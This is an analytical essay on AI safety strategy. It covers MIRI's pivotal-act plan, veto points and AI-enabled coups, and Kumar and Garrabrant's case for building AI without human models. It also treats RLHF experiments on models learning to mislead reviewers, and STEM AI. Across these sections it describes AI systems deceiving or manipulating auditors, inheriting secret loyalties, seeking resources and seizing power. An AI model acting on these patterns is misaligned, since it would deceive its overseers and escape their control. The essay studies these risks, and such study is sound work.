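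| Risk per year | After 5 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 5 per cent | 26 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 23 per cent | 79 per cent | over 99 per cent |

At either rate, a few years of fast-running thought would be much safer than a century of ordinary debate. Nobody knows the real rate, but it surely depends on who the operators are.

### A single veto over what comes next

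Yudkowsky expected the operators of the first task AI to have an unusual amount of power. The AI would be far weaker than a true superintelligence and could not defend anyone against one. Its designers would barely be able to stop it from creating one by accident. They would also have to stop everyone else from creating one, which would require an enormous amount of monitoring if other groups ran powerful AIs of their own. Running any further jobs on the original AI would be simpler and safer. All superhuman science and engineering would then pass through "a single effective veto point".

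People at that point could also veto the second step of the proposal, either by forbidding a successor AI outright or by approving one in principle and never finding the right moment. Yudkowsky imagined a universe in which 99.9 per cent of thinking beings had no civil rights because somebody on Earth had decided or voted that minds running on computers were not people. He considered this plausibly much worse than extinction. People would also be tempted to misuse the AI each time they gave it a task.

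He therefore wanted "trustworthy command", meaning that everyone in charge, including the whole board, should understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board should not object if the technical leaders prepare to erase the disks in case the board suddenly decides to publish the AI. He also wanted the leaders to be committed to the common good. In the long run they should aim for something like extrapolated volition, and in the meantime they should not try to do everything that seemed good to them.

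These requirements mostly concern what the leaders understand and intend. The plan to erase the disks is a practical safeguard, but it moves power from the board to the technical staff, and someone would then have to check the staff. A further requirement is a deep enough grasp of what can go wrong. On this, Yudkowsky wrote that success would essentially require trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, though he did not totally rule out a project led by Christiano. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but outsiders can hardly be expected to grant anyone a veto over the future on such a recommendation.

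Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* argues that the AI should carry out a task only if both the programmers and their overseers agree. Adding overseers without this rule may only pass the temptation to misuse the AI to people who deserve even less trust. Both groups must also be able to block a task in practice. The programmers' consent would mean little if the overseers could rebuild the technology in a month so that it obeyed only the overseers.

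Suppose that two groups must both agree, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of favouring a disastrous task and a 10 per cent chance of refusing to go on to value alignment. Compared with having one group, the chance that the AI carries out the task falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the chance that value alignment is blocked rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). Requiring agreement therefore helps to stop bad orders but makes endless postponement more likely. If the operators' authority expired unless both groups renewed it, one refusal would end the wait instead of prolonging it, but the wait might then end before anyone was ready.

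The project's contributors could keep some power after the delay ends. In one version of extrapolated volition on Arbital, the AI first works out what all of humanity would want. It then works out what the contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses that result to approve or reject the first. This check is meant to prevent a horrific outcome if most people turn out to be selfish at heart. It also gives contributors more influence over the future than everyone else has.

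### Critch's objection to planning a decisive act

Andrew Critch, in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), argued that a company could do harm merely by planning to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. It would need to hire people who were willing to be hostile towards the rest of the world. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and its staff would trust one another less as the company grew. Once they had AGI, they would feel pressure to use it quickly, before somebody could stop them. Employees who left would tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

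Critch accepted that if the world let other projects continue, one of them would probably build an AI that caused human extinction. But he denied that the leading company had to stop them itself. Before reaching AGI, the company would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could show to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger and who could then help to regulate the technology. He even favoured humanity having devices that could destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

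One commenter replied that people favour unilateral action because they have no way to convince an institution like the United Nations to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. Critch liked this framing.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), gives an example of a decisive change that many parties could make together. Several states and companies would each build part of an "AI immune system", including a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to shut down equipment running rogue AI. In the first comment, Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He meant his own example, burning all GPUs (the chips that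 run most AI), to be frank about how frightening such actions are. He thought Critch's proposal sounded less scary mainly because it was vague.

Yudkowsky was right that somebody would still have the power to decide when the devices fire, even if the construction were divided up. Sharing that decision among several states would stop any one group from using the system alone. But if the states also shared control over the second step, each might be able to block it, and the arithmetic for two groups would apply to a larger number of groups.

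How strongly Critch's criticism applies depends on the task. An AI that only designed a brain scanner would not have to touch anyone else's property, so rivals would have less to fear from it. But they would also remain free to build whatever they liked. The tasks that would end the danger most quickly are the ones most likely to provoke the fear and racing that Critch described.

Some evidence supports his belief that visible capabilities and dangers attract outside help. In autumn 2026 MIRI noted that AI company heads and more than a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown of the industry, and that a series of incidents had involved rogue AI. Nobody had to destroy GPUs to bring about these calls, though they fall far short of an enforceable rule.

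### Coups, and an AI that cannot recognise one

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines the danger that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state. Forethought considered leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters. Even a dictator currently depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. Replacing them with AI workers loyal to a single leader would remove this check. A company's head could also have its AI workforce build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass that loyalty on until a system that had it was running military robots. A few people could also keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade the public and break into computers.

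MIRI's plan creates some of these conditions on purpose. Forethought considered the risk significantly higher if one project is alone at the frontier, and recommended sharing powerful capabilities with several independent groups. Yudkowsky wanted a project that had a lead of at least a year and kept its discoveries secret. He expected that for at least a year people would be able to build AGI but not align it well enough for a decisive task, and he thought a leak during that time could destroy the world. Forethought advised governments to avoid a single centralised project unless it was necessary to reduce other risks. MIRI and its critics disagree about whether one is necessary.

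Leaving out human models would help with part of this, because the AI would be bad at persuasion and political strategy, which both require a good understanding of people. It could still design weapons and find many weaknesses in computer systems. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that such abilities will probably spread to other companies and eventually to open models, and that a much smaller group could then cause targeted political disruption.

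But the restriction also removes a safeguard. Forethought wanted developers to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties. A system that knows very little about people would have trouble recognising such a request. It could design a small, quiet drone without knowing whether the customer wanted it for wildlife surveys or for a coup. All the checks on such a system therefore have to come from the people and institutions around it, such as the rule that two groups must agree to each task.

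A coup would be dangerous even to those who wanted only a change of ruler. One commenter on a forum copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to control it, so a misaligned system could seize power for itself.

### Whether choosing the task already settles questions of value

Every decisive task that people have suggested would affect somebody's interests, so the two-step proposal would not postpone every question of value. Bensinger's example was destroying all computing clusters with more than four GPUs, though he said he would not actually choose this. Whoever gave that order would be deciding that no use of such a cluster, including weather forecasting and drug research, was worth the risk. If the task were scanning brains, the operators would have to choose whose brains to scan, and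 those people would then do much of the thinking about what the second AI should value.

Bensinger argued that preventing extinction differs from an ordinary seizure of power because everyone gains about equally if somebody does it and everyone loses if nobody does. He thought the universe held far more resources than everyone needed, so the operators would have nothing scarce to seize. They could also commit in advance to a plan like extrapolated volition that would give them no special influence over the long-term future. On this view, people can choose a decisive task from the few things nearly everyone agrees on, such as not being turned into paperclips.

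This argument is convincing about the aim of the task, but less so about the means. Two countries that both want to survive can still disagree about whose computers to destroy, who should inspect the rest and for how long. The answers would change how much power each country had when they decided on the second AI, and so influence who decides what is good in the long run.

A task decides less about values if people can undo its effects and many of them can still object afterwards. But a decisive task must have effects that a hostile or reckless group cannot undo, or the danger would soon return. The operators should therefore expect to make some value judgements at the start. A system without models of humans could give them almost no help, because it would have no information about what anyone stood to lose.

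### From a machine to a treaty

MIRI gave up on the plan because it did not expect anyone to solve the technical problems in time. By 2020, according to MIRI, its leaders had become pessimistic about its own research directions and the wider field. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said that even much better coordination would not be enough. He saw nothing a handful of cooperating projects could do to stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone within three months or two years. By 2022 he and Soares were no longer focusing on alignment research.

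In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI (2024) named public communication and policy change as its new top priority. It had become relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop developing the most advanced AI for a very long time. MIRI now calls for all AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty for this purpose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

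MIRI still wants a long delay, but it now relies on governments instead of a task AI to bring it about. This avoids giving a single company a veto over all superhuman science. But researchers would have no working AGI to learn from during the delay, and Bensinger had expected value alignment to need decades of such experience.

A commenter on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wrote that the benefit of a pause comes from using it for something in particular, and asked why MIRI would not want to sponsor research on the problems it thought people needed to solve. A staff member replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and would probably sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in its older programme on the mathematical foundations of AI to keep supporting it. MIRI now focused mainly on making a halt more likely.

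Others have kept the original order of steps. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* expresses the hope that the first people to command a superhuman AI will declare a worldwide moratorium and use the AI to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would then use the same AI to help solve value alignment and launch an autonomous AI before a sociopath gets control of the first one.

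## Kumar and Garrabrant's transit planner: the case for leaving human models out

MIRI's 2017 plan called for an AI with no more ability than its task required, but it did not specifically call for excluding knowledge of people. Ramana Kumar, a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for that exclusion two years later, using an example about public transport. In the example, the builders of a highly capable AI want it to design the mass transit system for a new city. The builders are not sure that the AI is safe, but they are confident enough to try. They run it in a sandbox (a closed test environment) on data for an invented city, then on data for some much odder cities, to see how it performs in unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and measurements. The builders must decide whether to give the AI the real city's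 data and build what it proposes.

Kumar and Garrabrant thought the decision should depend partly on whether the AI models humans. If it knows about tunnels, trains and passenger numbers but nothing about its reviewers, it cannot easily aim for their approval, so their approval is decent evidence that the design is good. An AI that knows what reviewers like may have aimed for approval rather than a good design. For example, a timetable might work only if no train is ever late. An AI without human models might propose it by mistake, and the reviewers might happen to miss the fault. An AI with good human models could look for faults that reviewers usually miss, and present the timetable on a map they find clear and attractive.

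Kumar and Garrabrant described the problem as a loss of independence in the audit. Human modelling raises the *mutual information* between the AI's output and the reviewers' judgement, meaning that each reveals more about the other. They expected the reviewers to be fooled to the extent that it is easier to produce a bad design that looks good than a good one.

### What a pass is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much the independence of the audit can matter. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that the reviewers pass 90 per cent of the good ones. They pass 10 per cent of the bad ones if the AI doesn't know its reviewers, and 60 per cent if it does. The chance that a passing design is good is

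P(good | pass) = P(good) × P(pass | good) / [P(good) × P(pass | good) + P(bad) × P(pass | bad)].

| Out of 1,000 designs | AI does not know its reviewers | AI knows its reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Bad designs that pass | 90 of 900 | 540 of 900 |
| Chance that a passing design is good | 90/180 = 50 per cent | 90/630 ≈ 14 per cent |

A second panel of reviewers would help much more in the first case. If its mistakes are independent of the first panel's, a design that passes both has a 90 per cent chance of being good. When the AI knows both panels, the chance is only 20 per cent, and if the same tricks fool both, the second panel adds nothing.

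The calculation assumes that both AIs produce equally many good designs. This favours the AI without human models, because knowing what riders want should help a designer. If the AI knows its reviewers, four in ten of its designs would have to be good, instead of one in ten, for a design that passes to have a 50 per cent chance of being good. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who later worked at DeepMind, made a similar objection. He agreed that making audits less independent increases the danger, but thought this mattered far less than getting the method of alignment right.

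Even without human models, the audit is not fully independent. If the reviewers reject a design, the builders will debug the AI and try again. Over several rounds, this favours versions of the AI whose faults the reviewers cannot see. If debugging raised the pass rate for bad designs from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that a passing design is good would fall from 50 to 33 per cent. Kumar and Garrabrant called this selection effect "outer-loop" pressure. They considered it weaker than the "in-loop" pressure from an AI that uses a model of its reviewers while it works, because in-loop pressure acts more often.

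### Evidence from language models

The jump from 10 to 60 per cent is invented, but researchers have tried to measure something similar. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which one model learns to predict people's ratings and a second is trained to produce answers that the first rates highly. The second model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before it was trained this way and 65.1 per cent afterwards, although the model was correct barely more often. It had learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

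Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the set-up. During training, the software cut the passages so short that in 86 to 88 per cent of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The model that scored it never saw the passage. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with full passages, a newer model and room to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and they no longer saw the score rise while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the tests on people or rerun the version that produced the 65.1 per cent, though its scoring model could not see the passage either.

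In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common practice. They had withheld the passage from the scoring model because real reviewers do not have time to check long documents. Chandna and colleagues accepted that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubted that this experiment showed how strong the effect is in normal training.

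The dispute fits Kumar and Garrabrant's condition quite well. Training could reward little besides persuasive argument when neither the model nor its judge could find the right answer, but when both had the full text, the model could score more easily by being right. A transit planner is therefore most likely to mislead when good designs are hard to find and reviewers cannot check them properly, and both would probably be true of a decisive task. The experiments test the effect of training for approval, but every model in them had learned from human text, so they cannot show how much safer an AI without human models would be.

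### Bugs, threats and simulated people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about ordinary programming errors. Suppose the builders intend a bounded task but accidentally create an AI that pursues some goal without limit, perhaps with a plus sign where there should be a minus. Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that the goal be about abstract puzzles rather than people, because the very worst outcomes depend on information about what people value.

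OpenAI had a bug of this kind while training its language model GPT-2. A code change reversed the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text fluent. Staff had told human raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. The model could not have failed so precisely without information about the raters' preferences.

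Kumar and Garrabrant shared Yudkowsky's concern about manipulation, and wrote that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". One commenter thought this sounded like magical thinking. A police analyst might train a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that the model was close to committing the perfect crime. The commenter was right about simple predictors, because they do not make plans. But an AI that searches through possible actions can use the same prediction to help a reviewer or to deceive one, so the closeness matters for that kind of AI.

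The essay's other reasons are less persuasive. If an AI cares about human values, someone could threaten those values to make it do what they want. Shah replied that he would still choose an aligned AI, even though it can be threatened and threats against an unaligned AI do its users no harm. Models of humans might be able to suffer, which was also one of Yudkowsky's worries. Finally, an AI that tries to predict people, who have goals and make plans, might create parts of itself that have goals and make plans too. Kumar and Garrabrant thought human modelling increased this risk only slightly.

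### How the riders get into the specification

Kumar and Garrabrant used the same example to show why human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so whoever specifies the task must include something about them. The builders could ask for the shortest average journey within a fixed budget and supply a table of the trips that people make. That table is a crude human model. It records no trips on routes that do not exist yet, and it cannot show that some people avoid a station because its underpass frightens them. An AI that minimises the average journey might also leave out a stop at a small hospital, since few people go there on any given day.

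One commenter pointed out that transit is an unusually easy case, because reliability and travel time can be measured without modelling anyone's opinion. Human values in general have no equally short list of measures. For transit, the builders could audit much of the design by simulating the network instead of using a panel, which would restore much of the audit's independence even if the AI knew a lot about people. They would still need to decide what the simulation should measure.

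They could also try to hide the people by presenting the city as an abstract puzzle about points and connections. But if traffic between the points peaks twice a day on five days out of seven, the AI could infer that the people who wrote the puzzle have a working week. Kumar and Garrabrant expected such traces to be stronger when someone has adapted a puzzle to represent a human problem. Only a very capable AI could learn much about its reviewers from traffic peaks, but the proposal requires such an AI.

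Kumar and Garrabrant also asked how anyone would get from solving problems that have nothing to do with people, such as proving theorems or manufacturing objects with atomic precision, to a good future. For instance, an AI might design a tunnelling machine that halves the cost of a metro but be unable to help the city choose which districts to connect. People would have to make that choice themselves or ask an AI that models humans.

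### Shah's reply: fewer bits, less danger and less use

Shah commented beneath the essay that he did not disagree with its reasoning but disagreed with its main thrust. He expected AI systems to have human models and wanted researchers to work out how to deal with them. He argued that an AI could behave in a huge number of ways, so someone has to supply information to pick out the behaviour that people want. He measured this information in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities.

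Suppose a transit plan consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to put a stop at the hospital. There are 2²⁰ possible plans, about a million. Ten bits of information about what the city wants would reduce them to 1,024, and 20 bits would leave one. A general preference for plans with little impact supplies only a few bits. Shah worried that an AI would treat those few bits as the whole answer. He thought that an AI with an impact limit strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would probably never do anything.

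Shah argued that the most useful AI is the one that gets the most information about what people want and interprets it correctly. But such an AI understands people very well, which brings back all the dangers the essay describes. An AI with less of this information would be less dangerous in this respect but also much less useful. Shah compared Apple's assistant Siri with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. He doubted that developers could give up so much performance under normal competition.

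Shah also applied the argument to research that Kumar and Garrabrant had listed as needing no human models, including AI that people can safely interrupt, limits on side effects, and containment. He thought these methods seemed independent of human models only because they addressed safety but not usefulness. A contained AI still needs information about what people want to do anything useful. He made a partial exception for tools with formal specifications, but expected their usefulness to reach a limit.

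One answer is that the first powerful AI does not have to be as useful as possible. Another commenter argued that its developers will have little time and very little experience with such systems, so they should make their job as easy as they can. The commenter said that avoiding manipulation, deception and mindcrime in the earliest systems would be "a very big deal", but admitted that nobody knew how to define a whitelist of subjects for an AI to think about. Garrabrant later gave Shah a similar answer. He thought it was very hard to separate all good behaviour from all bad behaviour, but perhaps possible to draw a simpler line that excludes the bad behaviour and includes enough good behaviour to get humanity through the danger.

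Shah also groups information about what people want with information about how they review plans. "Put a stop at the hospital" is one bit about what the city wants, but it is almost no help in deceiving a reviewer. To do that, the AI would need to know how reviewers read plans, what they skip and when they get tired. The operators can supply the first kind of information and withhold the second, at least for a short list of decisions. But a real city involves many thousands of decisions, and people notice some of their requirements only when a plan violates them. Shah's trade-off therefore holds for an AI that must work out unstated wishes, but is much weaker when the operators can state almost everything that matters in advance.

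### Whether ordinary concepts are already human

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could avoid human modelling even in principle. He argued that almost every practical way of dividing up the world is implicitly human, except perhaps quantum field theory. To limit a transit system's side effects, for example, its builders must decide what counts as a change to the city. Digging a tunnel moves a huge number of grains of soil and may crack one cathedral. A measure that counts the cathedral but ignores the soil contains a judgement about what people care about, even if its definition doesn't mention humans.

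A commenter replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, not to make the AI's concepts human-independent for its own sake. A definition that allows only the concepts of fundamental physics is the wrong one. This seems right for the audit. A concept like "building" may come from human interests, but having it doesn't make an AI much better at fooling a structural engineer.

Kulveit replied that no choice of definitions could remove the trade-off between avoiding human models and building something practical. He wanted to keep quantum field theory as a benchmark, because comparing a method with it might show where human modelling enters. He also suggested that if developers pushed hard to reduce human modelling, what remained might be mostly implicit and hard to understand. Another commenter thought people were more likely to overlook traces of themselves in an AI than to remove them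 all. In both cases, reviewers might trust a design too much because they wrongly believe its designer knows nothing about them. If they pass designs assuming a 50 per cent chance when the true figure is 14 per cent, they will be worse off than reviewers who know that the AI understands them and check its work accordingly.

### From a rule of design to an order of work

According to the audit argument, an AI that produces work should be designed to know nothing about the people who check that work. This is equally good advice at every stage of AI development. A city could follow it permanently by using one AI to plan routes and another that understands riders well to advise people on what to ask for.

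Kumar and Garrabrant did not propose an order of work. They noted that practical engineering research on safety almost always relied on human models, and that most of the exceptions were theoretical. They wanted more concrete proposals that avoided such models, and suggested that some existing methods might carry over if an algorithm replaced the person who gives the feedback. One commenter offered a reason to pursue both approaches at once. If three safeguards each work 60 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 94 per cent when they fail independently (1 − 0.4³), but 60 per cent when they always fail together.

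The argument needs further assumptions to support building AI without human models first. One is that audits matter most at the beginning, when developers may have little to rely on except their reviewers' opinion. A developer whose AI has already planned 20 successful metros can rely on that record. Another assumption is that developers can add knowledge of people to an AI more easily than they can remove it. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the transit example.

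Kumar and Garrabrant called human modelling a "configuration bit" that developers should probably set early. In their view, developers should either model humans very well or not at all, depending on whether modelling them is a good idea. This fits a plan to build two separate systems better than a plan to build one system that starts without human models and gradually acquires them.

The audit argument also makes the second step look harder. An AI that pursues human values must understand people well, so its audit falls in the right-hand column of the table, where a pass raises the chance of a good design only from 10 to 14 per cent. Waiting alone does not change this. Researchers would have to use the time to find evidence that does not depend on approval, or to become much better at building such an AI before anyone audits it. If nine in ten candidates were good instead of one in ten,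 a candidate that passed the same weak audit would have a 93 per cent chance of being good.

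## STEM AI: which decisive tasks could a science-only system perform?

Kumar and Garrabrant asked how a machine that proves theorems could lead to a good future, but they had no answer. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, examined a possible answer he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these subjects. They would also use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a neural network is computing, to make sure the model never considers anything outside these problems.

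Choosing the training data is not enough to keep the model from learning about humans, since even abstract problems contain clues about the people who wrote them. If the model began to infer something about those people, its developers would have to find the inference inside the network and stop it, which no existing tool can do reliably.

### Hubinger's four criteria

Hubinger judged all eleven proposals by two criteria of safety and two of competitiveness. One of the safety criteria, *outer alignment*, is whether people would like a model that tried to achieve what its training rewards. He thought STEM AI probably fails it. A perfect solver of technical problems would benefit from more computing power and from not being switched off, whatever the problems were about, and this would bring it into conflict with people. STEM AI could still be safe if training never produced such a solver.

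*Inner alignment* asks how developers can make sure that a model pursues the goal they trained it on. Keeping the model's own thoughts inside the sandbox does not fully ensure this, because the model might build a second model whose thoughts go outside. Hubinger thought developers could either use their tools to stop the model from containing any process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or allow only "myopic" search, which judges an answer by a fixed standard and ignores its effects. A total ban on search would be hard to apply to an AI scientist, since even choosing the next experiment involves some search. Hubinger hoped that either remedy would be easier without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant had also suspected that human models encourage an AI to form goals.

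STEM AI is *training-competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead could train it without losing that lead. Hubinger left open whether it would be. Machine learning had made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but nobody knew how far that progress would go compared with language modelling. By 2026 the strongest general problem-solvers were models trained on human text, which suggests that the science-only route is slower.

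*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger considered this one of the biggest difficulties, since a STEM AI could not run a company or teach a class. But he thought a STEM AI that solved a problem like protein folding or nanotechnology might bring larger economic gains than any other form of AI. It might also give its owners enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning a more general system, which is the idea behind the two-step proposal.

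### No help with the next AI

If the main purpose of the first advanced AI is to help align the second, STEM AI is a poor choice. Hubinger pointed out that every other proposal on his list could produce a system that does alignment research. STEM AI cannot, because its safety depends on not thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align an AI with them.

Some alignment research hardly mentions people. Decision theory, for example, studies how any agent should choose. In 2021, someone asked Garrabrant about this, noting that an AI reasoning about agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant said that such an AI already worried him, though less than one reasoning about humans. He was also unsure whether an AI could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents. If it could not, many plans of this kind would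 fail.

Interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, looks more like ordinary science, but the networks that people most need to understand contain many models of humans. A STEM AI that decoded one of these networks would learn those models. It could instead develop its methods on networks that predict weather or protein shapes, and researchers could then apply the methods to chat assistants without the AI's help. This would give researchers better tools for studying networks, but not a theory of what people want.

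Hubinger's objection is weaker if other AI systems can do the alignment research. Researchers in the restricted phase could still use less capable assistants that know a lot about people. The question is then whether people and those assistants can do the work without the most capable system.

### Inventions that rivals can use

Hubinger also objected that STEM AI would advance technology but not our understanding of alignment. Its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be safe. He compared the result to Bostrom's "vulnerable world", in which technology has reached a stage where catastrophe is very likely unless people govern themselves much better.

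Cheaper computer chips are an example. Suppose training a dangerous AI costs $10 billion, five organisations can afford it, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵). If a STEM AI designs a chip that cuts the cost to $1 billion, and 50 organisations can afford that, the chance rises to about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The developers could keep the design secret, but then they could not sell it to pay for their project. If they do sell it, alignment researchers have to finish their work before more organisations use the cheaper chips to train dangerous AI.

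Hubinger suggested concentrating the AI on inventions that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, but thought it quite unclear how feasible or helpful this would be. Research on emulation could also have dangerous side effects. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that an emulated person would be a more or less aligned AGI, but argues that research towards one is likely to do humanity great harm. For example, AI developers could copy the brain's learning methods long before anyone can copy a whole brain. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, expects this effect to be small at present funding levels, and estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day. That estimate is less reassuring for Hubinger's plan, because a powerful STEM AI could do far more neuroscience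 than $100 million buys.

### Three claims joined together

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the idea in February 2021, in a conversation they published that August. Garrabrant's case for working on it rested on three claims: that developers can build a very capable AI that only does work like physics, that such an AI is enough to save the world, and that it is less risky than an AI that models humans. He gave the third claim a moderate probability and the second a small one that was still too large to ignore.

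Garrabrant gave no figures, but he thought the chance that all three claims were true was high enough to deserve a lot of attention, especially since so few people were working on the approach. For example, if the claims were independent and STEM AI had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, a 10 per cent chance of being sufficient and a 60 per cent chance of being safer, the combined chance would be 3 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6).

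Shah said he was only slightly more pessimistic about each claim. Lowering each of the three chances by a fifth cuts the product by about half, to 1.5 per cent. They disagreed more about how likely other plans were to work. Shah thought that training an AI under close human supervision was likely to work, and more than a hundred times as likely as the plan without human models. If he gave supervision a 50 per cent chance, he must have given the other plan less than 0.5 per cent, or an average of less than about 17 per cent for each claim. Garrabrant doubted that any known plan was likely to succeed, so he wanted people to explore several with different weaknesses.

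### Telling physics from manipulation

By the time of the conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that they make an AI hard to supervise. If inspectors find that part of an AI that designs magnets for medical scanners predicts which diagrams reviewers prefer, they can stop the AI at once, because magnet design does not require that prediction. They would learn very little from the same discovery in a chat assistant, because an assistant needs to know what readers find clear. The inspectors would have to work out whether it was using this knowledge to explain or to deceive.

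Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish an AI's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI trying to manipulate its supervisors from one honestly following their method. Shah agreed that supervision becomes harder when the desired behaviour is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic about supervision in general.

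It is unclear how inspectors would recognise a thought about humans. Garrabrant imagined a test similar to a method for reducing racial bias in a network that scores loan applicants. A second network predicts the applicants' race from the first network's last layer, and developers train the first network until the predictions fail, though a better predictor might still succeed. Garrabrant wanted something much better and suspected that the right concept did not exist yet. The test would also have to ignore harmless overlap, because information about the length of a day also reveals something about when people sleep. An audience member suggested counting only information about people that does not already follow from physics and other background facts.

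### Marking the answer or the reasoning

An AI can also learn about people from the way developers train it, even if its task has nothing to do with people. Shah preferred a form of supervised training, Christiano's "iterated distillation and amplification". A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI. Developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly, and repeat the process with the new AI. Shah first argued that what an AI learns about humans depends mainly on its task, so this method could produce a physics system that knew very little about them. Garrabrant replied that people would also supervise how the AI reasons, which would give it a lot of information about humans whatever the question.

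Shah accepted this. An AI learns almost nothing about people when a program checks its predicted boiling point against a measurement, but when a person marks its reasoning, it learns what that person finds clear or suspicious. Using numbers he said he had made up, Shah guessed that marking the reasoning might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but increase it by only 1 per cent in a marketing system. Both systems could still gain the same absolute amount. If the physics system starts with 100 units of human information and the marketing system with 90,000, each gains 900.

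Grading only the AI's answers is also risky, because the AI has to discover how to reason through a process like evolution and may reason in ways that nobody understands. Garrabrant thought this danger was different in kind from the danger of human models, and he was not sure which was greater. Shah expected learning from people how to reason to be so much easier that it would usually be the best approach.

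### What a stronger system would find out

Shah mostly accepted the safety claim for an AI somewhat more intelligent than humans, which would struggle to act against operators it could not predict. But he was much more afraid of a vastly superhuman STEM AI than of an equally intelligent AI trained under supervision. An AI with goals may seek more resources and investigate the outside world, where it would find people, quickly learn about them, and act against them. An AI trained under supervision might at least have learned to pursue what its operators want. Garrabrant did not intend to use STEM AI indefinitely.

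Shah's fear implies that the three claims are not independent, because a harder task requires a more intelligent AI, which is more likely to relearn what its developers withheld. The 60 per cent figure in the multiplication should therefore represent the chance that an AI strong enough for the decisive task is still safer, which may be much lower than the chance for a weaker AI.

Whether technical ability is enough depends on how hard the task is. After Garrabrant mentioned brain scanning, someone in the audience asked for another plausible example. Garrabrant said he could not give a good one based on known physics. He could only imagine a universe in which solving one difficult computing problem gave people unlimited computing power. The answer therefore also depends on which technologies physics allows and what people could do with them. Five candidates are worth examining.

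### Whole-brain emulation

The AI would provide methods for scanning a brain and running it as software. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish an emulation from a simulation using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model is a simulation. It can imitate the writer, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits. An emulation reproduces the causal processes inside the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The decisive task requires emulations because the emulated researchers must think about problems they have never written about.

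A science-only AI could do much of the work of mapping a mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion. The corrections account for more than 95 per cent of the total, and they require knowledge of what cells look like, not of psychology.

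Workers or robots would still have to preserve, slice, stain and image the brain tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that this and the necessary experiments would take at least six months after the arrival of superintelligent AI, and more realistically over a year. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse first, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back to record an important molecule they had missed.

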